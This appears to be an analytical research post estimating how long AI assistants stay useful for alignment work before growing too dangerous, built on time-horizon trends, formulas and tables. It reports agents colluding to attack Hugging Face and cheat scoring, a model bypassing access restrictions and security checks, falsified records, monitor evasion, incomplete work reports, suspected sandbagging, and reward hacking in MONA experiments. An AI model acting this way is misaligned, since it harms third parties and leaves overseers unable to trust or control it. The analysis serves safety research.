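Someone planning an attack over several months may need an assistant for only a few hours, for the steps they can't do themselves. The person keeps track of the plan, so the assistant's short horizon hardly matters. The upper edge of the safe window therefore gives no protection against this kind of misuse, and developers have to limit it by other means. OpenAI, for example, reserved GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

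An assistant could also plant a flaw in research that people later rely on. OpenAI describes this danger in the GPT-6.2 Astra system card (the safety report published with the model), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi. A model could change evaluation results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. OpenAI warns that such work may look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but could weaken the safety measures for later models if it gets through review.

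In the deception-probe project, an assistant could label a few hundred lies, all of the same kind, as honest answers. This might take minutes. The probe would then miss such lies, and a laboratory that used the probe to monitor its models could miss them for years.

A flaw like this would lead to a catastrophe only if some later model behaved dangerously in just the way the probe misses, and an assistant that can't carry out a long plan would struggle to arrange that. But an honest mistake in the labels would damage the probe just as much. A short horizon therefore does little to reduce the danger from bad research, which depends on how well people check the research and how much they rely on it.

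### Benchmark failures and dangerous successes

Even a small chance of completing a harmful project matters, because a single success may be enough to cause a catastrophe. On a success curve with METR's average steepness of 0.6, an agent has less than a 1% chance of completing a month-long task (160 hours) only if its 50% horizon is shorter than about 48 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already longer than that in early 2025.

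This calculation extends the curve far beyond the tasks METR has used, and it ignores opposition. A company under attack changes its passwords and disconnects its servers, but benchmark tasks include no such resistance. A month-long harmful project is probably harder than a month-long benchmark task, so the true chance of success is probably lower, though nobody knows by how much.

Agents may also be better at harmful work than at the average benchmark task. The time horizons that the UK AI Security Institute measures on cyber tasks have grown about as fast as METR's. OpenAI's ratings under its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities, suggest that cyber skill became a serious concern before research skill did.

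Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI defined a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, both of which describe an AI working largely alone. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

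OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, but in August 2026 it announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed that rating in September. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for self-improvement, which covers the ability to advance AI research. The table lists these ratings beside the models' benchmark horizons.

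| Model | 50% horizon | Judgment of danger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | Low risk of automating AI research or replicating on its own (METR) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11, 71 or over 270 hours | High for cyber (OpenAI) |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | Critical for cyber (OpenAI) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not reported | Critical for cyber, High for self-improvement (OpenAI) |

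The ratings cover what a model can do, not what it tends to do or what its safeguards let customers do. They are also a developer's judgments of its own products, and a Critical rating for cyber doesn't mean the same level of danger as a Critical rating for self-improvement would. Even so, a model with a horizon of about a week can apparently attack well-protected systems by itself, although it would fail at most month-long benchmark tasks. This is strong evidence that failing general benchmarks doesn't rule out harm through hacking.

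A model might also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own tests of biological knowledge showed very little progress between the two models, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model did worse when it recognised that it was being tested. Differences between the tests' questions could also explain the gap, so this is weak evidence of deliberate failure. But if models do hold back, their measured horizons are too short, and they will reach the upper edge of the safe window before the measurements show it.

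### Many agents working together

The case for using short-horizon assistants in research depends on people being able to split long projects into short tasks, as Chen and colleagues did with their search for training methods. If useful projects can be split this way, some harmful ones presumably can too.

Suppose a month-long project consists of 20 pieces that each take a skilled person a day, and agents have a 50% chance of completing each piece. With one attempt per piece, the chance of finishing the project is about one in a million. With five independent attempts per piece, and a reliable way of recognising the successful ones, the chance rises to 97% for each piece and 53% for the whole project. Real attempts at the same task tend to fail together, so extra agents help less than this. Someone would also have to divide the work and join the results, and premise 3 could still hold if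 only an agent with a long horizon could do that.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked together for several days without permission. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks. Agents found a way to exchange messages, began looking for ways to cheat the scoring program, and went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

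According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator. During its active periods, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator.

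According to METR, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. The project also outlasted the work of individual agents, since the coordinator had taken over from the agent that started the exchange.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) describes a six-day attack. In METR's chronology, the attack began on 11 July and wound down after many agents' runs ended on the 12th, so six days better matches the whole period of messaging. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, because there was so much material. The exact counts may change, but there is little doubt that hundreds of agents worked together.

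The incident makes premise 3 unsafe to rely on for today's models, because a group of agents can have a longer horizon than any agent in it. METR measures agents one at a time, so its chart wouldn't show this. But the incident doesn't show what a group of short-horizon agents could do. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon was at least 11 hours by METR's lowest estimate, and an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Agents with one-hour horizons might have lost track of who was doing what. The attack also fell far short of a catastrophe.

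### Short training and long-range aims

Even a capable group of agents is less dangerous if none of them has goals beyond finishing the current task. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended a version of the premise that agents will lack such goals. He agreed that developers could easily train models to be deceptive by accident. But because developers run reinforcement learning on episodes of a week or a month at most, he expects models to learn to pursue short-term reward, not to form the ambitious long-range aims that would lead them to seek power.

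Premise 4 is about training, whereas a time horizon measures ability. A model trained only on short tasks may still be able to do long ones, just as a model trained to predict the next word can write a coherent page. A model with a short measured horizon may therefore have been trained on long tasks, and one with a long horizon may have no long-range aims.

Training that deliberately ignores later consequences is called myopic, or short-sighted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that leads to the largest total:

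r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

- r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next one, and so on.
- γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Myopic training sets γ to 0, which leaves only r₁. The model then has no incentive to set up later rewards, but it may also miss useful actions whose benefits come later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which addresses this by adding a second reward, a₁, so that training favours the action with the largest r₁ + a₁. The second reward is an overseer's estimate of how much the current step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

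In one MONA experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered every case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough and trivial tests both get a reward of 0.9, and that the program then gets 0.6 against thorough tests and 1.0 against trivial ones. The total is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so ordinary training with γ = 1 favours trivial tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the test-writing step, which are equal, so the agent has no reason to start writing trivial tests.

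Ordinary training taught Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests it hadn't seen. When trained with MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

In a second experiment, the model summarised loan applications, then accepted or rejected them on the basis of its summaries. It wasn't supposed to use the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. But Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to carry the nationality over into its decision without the monitor detecting it. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance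 didn't change, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw this happen. Agents trained to look only one step ahead did the task as intended, but those trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera with one block and then push both into the hole. When the overseer's estimates were poor, agents had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Developers will therefore often have reason to lengthen the training horizon, even though this makes such cheating more likely.

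MONA can't prevent a harmful act that takes only one step, such as telling a user what he wants to hear. It also leaves the model an incentive to mislead the overseer, since approval is part of the reward. It removes only the incentive for long-range aims that comes from this training, so such aims could still come from elsewhere, such as the character a developer tries to give the model. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the cheating on loans returned when the approval came from simulating what would happen next.

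The method suggests a way to set the upper edge of a safe window. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable damage, and no larger than people can evaluate accurately. In the probe project, developers could reward an agent for an hour's analysis based on a reviewer's judgment of it, regardless of the probe's final score. But both experiments with language models had only two steps, so they give little evidence about steps that take a person hours.

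Process supervision is an older and broader form of the idea. *The spectrum* (2022), by the AI research organisation Ought, contrasts systems that learn from how their results turn out with systems that people build from steps they understand. Its example is a literature review. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could clarify the question, search for studies, discard the unreliable ones and combine the rest. People can judge each step without waiting to see what happens to the person's health.

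Ought wanted to use process supervision for long tasks whose results come too late or cost too much to learn from, including alignment research. It also expected strong pressure to train whole systems on their final results instead, because this almost always improves whichever score a developer cares about. Systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Ought hoped that people would prefer process supervision for high-stakes work once the dangers became clear, provided somebody had developed it in time.

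Developers' incentives still favour long tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises a 6.2-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on an internal benchmark of complex, long workflows from fields such as consulting and finance. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would reduce performance and don't recommend it for current systems. A company that limited itself to short training episodes would probably lose customers to one that didn't, so premise 4 is likely to weaken as episodes get longer. OpenAI has already built a model that can work by itself for very long periods, though it hasn't published how long the training episodes were.

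The attack on Hugging Face is a different problem for premise 4. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. If so, they were after a good score on the current task, the sort of short-term aim that Shah expects from this training. Yet hundreds of them broke into another company's systems. Short-term aims make a years-long hidden plan less likely, but they don't prevent serious harm over a few days.

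### Checking short pieces of work

Premise 5 is weakest for conceptual work, where an error can be brief and persuasive. An assistant might argue in one paragraph that it doesn't matter if the probe misses flattery, because a flatterer isn't trying to deceive anyone about facts. A reviewer can read this in a minute and agree, but finding the mistake may require working out what the laboratory needs the probe for, which could take days.

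Even good reviewers let some errors through when there is a lot to review. Suppose agents deliver 1,000 pieces of work a month and 2% of them contain a serious flaw. Reviewers who catch 90% of the flawed pieces still accept two a month. If they catch only half, as they might with conceptual arguments, they accept ten. A faster assistant makes this worse because it produces more work to review, while the number of reviewers may not grow.

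An assistant's work is much easier to check when it reports honestly. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. METR found that agents had falsified records, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident. Reviewers who rely on such records may approve something that never happened.

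Checking each action separately also isn't enough if the harm comes from a combination of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes incidents with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. In one, the model improved a method for training small language models. OpenAI had told it to share the result only on the company's internal chat, but results for the public contest it was working on were supposed to go on a public website. After about an hour, the model got around the restrictions on outside access and posted the result there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen and used it.

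In another incident, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it deliberately worked around the check. OpenAI explains that each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result. Its earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. Persistence lets an agent finish long tasks, but it also gives the agent more chances to get past a safeguard.

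None of OpenAI's existing tests had revealed these problems. The company suspended access, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. Checking can therefore improve after a failure, which helps if the failure is a leaked training method but not if it is a catastrophe. This model had also openly stated that it was getting around the security check, and a model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch.

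### Candidates for the upper edge

Evidence from 2026 counts against premises 2 and 3, at least for hacking and for the strongest models. Premise 1 still has some force for an AI that has to survive and gain power on its own. These points suggest four candidates for the upper edge of the safe window, all measured in newcomers' hours, as on METR's scale. The table uses METR's average steepness of 0.6 to estimate how often an agent at each candidate edge would complete longer tasks.

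| Upper edge (50% horizon) | Success on week-long tasks | Success on month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | 20% | 7% |
| A working week (40 hours) | 50% | 23% |
| A working month (160 hours) | 77% | 50% |
| No horizon is a safe limit | not applicable | not applicable |

A working day is the cautious choice of limit. People could review most of an assistant's finished work daily, before anything else depends on it. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max low-risk when the interval for its horizon extended to almost six hours, which also supports a limit near this length. A limit of one working day would have excluded GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a horizon of 11 hours or more, already had a High rating for cyber, and took part in the Hugging Face attack. The main objection is that a limit this low rules out assistants that could do much of the work on a project like the probe study.

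The case for putting the upper edge of the safe window at a working week is that models with horizons up to roughly this length caused real but limited harm in 2026, and people discovered and contained the incidents. But GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cyber at about a week, so for agents that can reach outside networks, the upper edge can't reasonably be later than a week and may well be earlier. Keeping an agent off those networks would make a week easier to defend, but the July incidents showed that such restrictions can fail.

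Setting the safe window's upper limit at a one-month horizon assumes that the only possible catastrophe is an AI escaping and gaining power over many months. On Ngo's scale, a 1-month AGI could found a company and supervise large projects, and a successful escape would probably require similar abilities. Shah's point about short training episodes also suggests that models below this limit wouldn't have the necessary aims. Both arguments are reasonable, but the limit leaves little margin, since an agent with a one-month horizon would complete half of all month-long tasks. The limit also ignores hacking, where the danger has apparently come much sooner.

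The last view is that no time horizon is short enough to make an assistant safe. This view best accounts for misuse and flaws in research, because neither requires the AI to complete a long task. A laboratory that held this view would decide what an assistant may do based on its access, its training and how well people can check its work. The laboratory would still have some reason to track the horizon, because it affects how far an agent can get before anyone notices.

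For harm that an AI does alone, the most reasonable central estimate of the longest safe horizon is a week. A cautious estimate is a day and an optimistic one is a month. For research that a laboratory relies on, the limit comes when its reviewers can no longer catch a serious flaw. That could be well over a week for code with good tests, but less than an hour for a conceptual argument.

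## Calculating the length of the window

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant pace, the length of the safe window is:

W = D × log2(U/L)

- W is the length of the window in months.
- D is the doubling time in months.
- L is the lower edge, the time horizon at which assistants become useful enough.
- U is the upper edge, the time horizon at which they become too dangerous, in the same unit as L.

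The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the two edges. Suppose the window opens when the time horizon reaches a working day (8 hours) and closes when it reaches a working month (160 hours). The upper edge is 20 times the lower one, which is about 4.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Origin | Window from 8 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | fast end of METR's interval for TH2 | 9 months |
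| 3.6 months | METR's provisional estimate for TH2 | 15.6 months |
| 4.9 months | slow end of that interval | 21 months |
| 7 months | METR's original estimate | 30 months |

### Why only the ratio of the edges matters

If today's horizon is h, the horizon reaches the lower edge after D × log2(L/h) months and the upper edge after D × log2(U/h) months. Subtracting the first time from the second cancels h, so the length of the window doesn't depend on how capable today's models are.

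The ratio between the window's edges doesn't depend on whose hours we measure them in. If experts are five times faster than newcomers, 8 and 160 hours for a newcomer are 1.6 and 32 hours for an expert, and the ratio is still 20. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered wouldn't affect the ratio either, because it would change every horizon by the same factor of 2.3.

Doubling the ratio lengthens the window by one doubling time, so moving the upper edge from one working month to two adds only 3.6 months at METR's latest pace. To double the window from 15.6 months to 31, the ratio would have to rise from 20 to 400, which puts the upper edge at 3,200 hours, or twenty working months. If danger begins at 100 hours rather than 160, the window is less than two and a half months shorter.

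The cancellation works only if both edges are measured with the same task suite and the same success rate. The move from TH1.0 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 0.6 doublings, so dating one edge on the old suite and the other on the new one could make the window's length wrong by more than two months.

### When the window opens and closes

To put dates on the window, we need today's horizon. GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours, or a working week. *The Real World vs the Graphs* reproduces a similar estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to put the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours. The estimate has no stated success rate, so it supports the 40-hour figure only loosely. Starting from 30 hours instead of 40 would delay every date below by a month and a half.

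Going from 40 hours to 200, the length of the longest TH2 tasks, takes 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months at 3.6 months each. Starting from mid-November 2026, the time horizon would reach 200 hours in late July 2027. Kinniment and colleagues reportedly made a naive extrapolation that also reaches 200 hours in July 2027. METR doesn't offer it as a forecast, since it only continues the fitted line. METR might also be unable to confirm a 200-hour horizon, because TH2 has no tasks longer than that.

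The 160-hour edge is two doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, the window closes in June 2027. It would close in March 2027 if the doubling time were 2.1 months, in September 2027 if it were 4.9 months, and in January 2028 if it were seven months. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in early September, as METR does when it fits its trend, makes all these dates more than two months earlier.

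Only about seven of the window's 15.6 months remain. Counting back from 40 hours at 3.6 months per doubling puts the start of the window, at 8 hours, in March 2026. It probably started slightly earlier, since Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours in February. With a seven-month doubling time from here on, the window lasts about two years, from early 2026 to January 2028. This is shorter than the 30 months in the table because horizons grew faster through the first part of the range.

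Researchers' opinions also suggest that AI is already useful enough for some work. OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. This is above the 1.5-fold speed-up used earlier to set the lower edge for mixed projects. However, the estimate is based only on opinion, and it concerns AI research in general.

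Seven more months at a 1.5-fold speed-up would produce 10.5 months' worth of research, a gain of 3.5 months. Adding researchers can increase output by as much or more. OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, as it hired more people and existing staff moved to that work.

### The window with more realistic edges

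The optimistic estimate for the window's upper edge is 160 hours. The lower edge is the point where agents become useful, which is about 2 hours of expert work for alignment failures that a program can score, and about 16 hours for a mixed project such as the deception-probe study when checking takes little effort. An expert's hour corresponds to between 5 and 18 newcomers' hours on METR's scale, so the lowest estimate for the lower edge is about 10 hours, slightly above the 8 hours used here. The table gives the window in months for these edges, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months.

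| Lower edge, in newcomers' hours | Upper edge 8 hours | Upper edge 40 hours | Upper edge 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (scored failures, experts 5 times faster) | −1.2 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| 36 (scored failures, experts 18 times faster) | −7.8 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| 80 (mixed project, experts 5 times faster) | −12.0 | −3.6 | 3.6 |
| 288 (mixed project, experts 18 times faster) | −18.6 | −10.3 | −3.1 |

A negative number means that assistants become too dangerous before they become useful enough. At −3.6 months, for example, the gap is 3.6 months.

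If the upper edge is a working week, which is the central estimate, the window for scored failures lasts from two weeks to seven months, and mixed projects have no window. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was already about a week, so on that estimate the window had closed by autumn 2026. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because the gap between newcomers and experts may shrink on long projects. But even the fivefold ratio gives a mixed project a window of at most 3.6 months.

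### Separate curves for help and harm

The formula assumes that one horizon determines both usefulness and danger. In practice, help may require an 80% success rate on judgment tasks, while harm may require 50% or less on tasks that a program can check, such as breaking into a server. Each then needs its own curve:

W = D₂ × log2(U/B) − D₁ × log2(L/A)

- A is today's horizon for the helpful work, at the success rate that work needs.
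- B is today's horizon for the harmful work, at the success rate that harm needs.
- D₁ is the doubling time of the helpful horizon, and D₂ that of the harmful one.

The left-hand term is the time until agents become too dangerous, and the right-hand term is the time until they become useful enough. If both horizons double every D months, the formula simplifies to:

W = D × (log2(U/L) − log2(B/A))

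Each doubling of the ratio of the harmful horizon to the helpful one therefore shortens the window by one doubling time. With edges of 8 and 160 hours, the window disappears once the harmful horizon is more than 20 times the helpful one.

Changing only the success rate removes most of that margin. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons were 3.4 doublings apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% horizon was a record, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. By these measures, the model moved closer to the upper edge of the window but hardly any closer to the lower edge.

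Horizons also differ by type of task. METR's data on messy tasks suggested that horizons for work such as writing a research paper might be 7 to 45 times shorter than those for its benchmark tasks. The table applies these gaps to window edges of 8 and 160 hours, again with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Helpful work | Harmful work | Gap in doublings | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on checkable tasks | 50% on checkable tasks | 0 | 15.6 months |
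| 80% on checkable tasks | 50% on checkable tasks | 3.4 | 3.2 months |
| 80% on judgment tasks, horizon 7 times shorter | 50% on checkable tasks | 6.2 | −6.9 months |
| 80% on judgment tasks, horizon 45 times shorter | 50% on checkable tasks | 8.9 | −16.5 months |
| 80% on checkable tasks | 10% on checkable tasks | 8.8 | −16.3 months |

The negative window in the last row depends on METR's logistic curve. With Ord's half-life curve, the 80% and 10% horizons are only 3.4 doublings apart, and the window lasts 3.4 months. The rows for judgment tasks are also rough estimates.

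OpenAI's staff consider AI worse than themselves at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Taking over much of the checking is one way an assistant could lower the edge for conceptual work, but an assistant with this weakness can't do that.

The two horizons may also grow at different rates. Suppose unsupervised help requires an 80% success rate on tasks that take experts an hour. OpenAI's agents would reach that level in about nine and a half months if their 80% horizon doubles every five months, and in three years if it doubles every 19. A harmful horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 160 hours in 7.2 months. The window would then be −2.3 months with the five-month doubling time and −29 months with the 19-month one. The 19-month figure is very uncertain,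 but the window is negative with either.

Slower progress doesn't turn a negative window into a positive one. If both horizons doubled every seven months instead of every 3.6, the −6.9 months in the table would become −13.3, because more time would pass between the dangerous stage and the useful stage. A slower pace would still postpone the danger and give people longer to do the research themselves. To make the window positive, a laboratory has to change the edges or the gap between the curves, for instance by finding a reliable way to score work that now needs expert judgment, or by cutting agents off from systems they could attack.

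These results apply to one kind of work at a time. The window for writing well-tested code could be open in autumn 2026 even if the window for choosing research directions never opens.

### A gap between benchmarks and real work

Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark and real horizons at OpenAI. That gap amounts to five doublings, or 18 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months. It can lengthen or shorten the calculated window, depending on whether it applies to helpful work, harmful work or both.

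| Where the gap applies | Window opens | Window closes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither edge | March 2026 | June 2027 | 15.6 months |
| Both edges | September 2027 | end of 2028 | 15.6 months |
| Lower edge only | September 2027 | June 2027 | −2.6 months |
| Upper edge only | March 2026 | end of 2028 | 33.7 months |

If real-world conditions slow agents down equally in research and in attacks, the window stays the same length but starts and ends a year and a half later. That would give people more time to prepare, but the assistants would be less useful in the meantime.

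Naam's data come only from work that researchers gave to agents, so they are evidence of a delay only at the lower edge. The delay may be smaller for attacks, because an outsider breaking into an unfamiliar system is a newcomer to it, as METR's contractors are to the systems they work on, while a research assistant has to compete with people who know their own systems well. But attackers also face defenders, which could lengthen the delay. A delay at the upper edge alone would require real attacks, but not real research, to be much harder than benchmarks suggest, and that fits poorly with the evidence from OpenAI and Google.

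The figure of 33 is probably too high. If the gap is 15-fold, as calculated from Claude Mythos Preview's horizon, a delay at the lower edge alone would leave a window of 1.5 months.

Applying this correction on top of the earlier ones for experts' hours and messy tasks would involve double counting. The gap that Naam measured already includes much of both effects, because real research is messy and the people who do it know their systems.

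### Comparison with dated forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, updated its forecasts in November 2026. According to the update, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, all its forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI able to take over AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 a little below 50%.

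OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says its reports on research acceleration shouldn't be read as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers mentions tentative extrapolations suggesting AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Constant doubling from 40 hours in mid-November 2026 would produce these 50% horizons on the dates in question:

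| Date | Forecast or target | Horizon if D is 3.6 months | Horizon if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures) | 3.4 working months | 1 working month |
| March 2028 | automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | 5.4 working months | 1.2 working months |
| Mid-2028 | months-long research projects (September paper) | 10.7 working months | 1.7 working months |

The mid-2028 date follows from METR's trend alone. Even if the 10.7 months measure how long newcomers take and experts are five times faster, agents would by then have a horizon of about two months of expert time. The AI Futures forecasters must expect more than constant doubling, because a model that completes half of all well-specified three-month tasks can still be poor at choosing what to work on. Their main reason was a METR report estimating that AI had helped Anthropic's progress reach nearly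 twice its historical rate, which would shorten the doubling time.

If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the horizon reaches a working month in June 2027, before all three dates. A laboratory that plans to use safe assistants until an automated researcher arrives would therefore have to rely on them past the optimistic upper edge of the window.

Eli Lifland of AI Futures worries that humanity may lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, and Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. Counted from late November 2026, both ranges include June 2027. But thezvi describes both forecasts as reactions to METR's report on Anthropic, so they aren't independent of METR's work and only weakly confirm that date.

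Such forecasts can also change quickly. Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after that one report. At the pace METR currently measures, time horizons would double ten times in three years, more than twice the number of doublings needed to go from 8 hours to 160.

An earlier prediction allows a partial check. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a member of METR's staff in early 2026, guessed that the true horizon on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The trend reaches only about 53 hours by then, starting from 40 hours in mid-November. The guess therefore looks about three months too early, although GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has no published horizon and may be ahead of the trend.

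The original AI 2027 scenario was further off on this measure. According to *The Real World vs the Graphs*, it had agents completing software tasks of several months by late 2026 and of more than a year by the end of 2027. Two working months would be 320 hours, three doublings above GPT-6 Astra's horizon, so the measured horizon was about 11 months behind the scenario. But AI Futures calculates that, if METR's report is right, AI's speedup of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. Time horizons and research speed evidently don't have to advance together, so a window calculated from horizons could miss danger that comes from faster research.

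### Which input matters most

The doubling time, which attracts the most attention, affects only how long or short the window is. Whether the window is positive depends on its edges and on the gap between helpful and harmful work. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, starting from edges of 8 and 160 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months and no gap. The inputs are ordered by how much they change the result.

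| Input | Range | Window in months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33-fold gap between benchmark and real work | lower edge only, or upper edge only | −2.6 to 33.7 | 36 |
| Success rates | 80% for help and 10% for harm, or the same for both | −16.3 to 15.6 | 32 |
| Doubling time | 2.1 to 7 months | 9 to 30 | 21 |
| Type of task | helpful horizon 45 times shorter, or the same | −4.2 to 15.6 | 20 |
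| Lower edge | 288 to 10 hours | −3.1 to 14.4 | 17 |
| Upper edge | 8 to 160 hours | 0 to 15.6 | 16 |
| Errors in human times that affect the trend | doubling time 10% shorter or longer | 14 to 17.1 | 3 |
| Today's horizon | 2.3 times shorter or longer than 40 hours | 15.6 | 0, but both dates move by up to 4.3 months |

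## Allowing for changes in the pace of progress

A window of 15.6 months assumes that every doubling takes as long as the one before. Suppose instead that each doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took. If the first takes D months, the second takes rD and the third r²D, and n doublings together take:

T = D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last if r = 0.9, and 10% more if r = 1.1. If r = 1, the time is nD. The table starts from METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Its last column covers only the two doublings that separated GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours from the 160-hour edge in mid-November 2026.

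| r | Whole window, 8 to 160 hours | Remaining part, 40 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.1 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.9 | 13.2 months | 6.8 months |
| 1 | 15.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 1.1 | 18.3 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.2 | 21.6 months | 7.9 months |

When r is below 1, the formula can only describe a limited stretch of growth. At r = 0.8, infinitely many doublings would fit into 18 months (3.6 / 0.2), making the time horizon infinite, so the doubling times must stop shrinking before then.

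Gradual acceleration would barely shorten the remaining window. Even at r = 0.8, the window would close only three weeks earlier than at a constant pace. A sudden change would matter much more. If the doubling time immediately halved to 1.8 months, the window would close in early March 2027 instead of June.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence of a sudden change comes from a study of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff had access to the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and records of spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff.

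METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain overall than that interval suggests. It wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and the news agency AP reports that METR's team disagreed internally.

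Like METR's time horizons, AECI covers well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further.

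Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

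METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no convincing evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would hold back progress in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, which makes it one of the weaker parts of the study.

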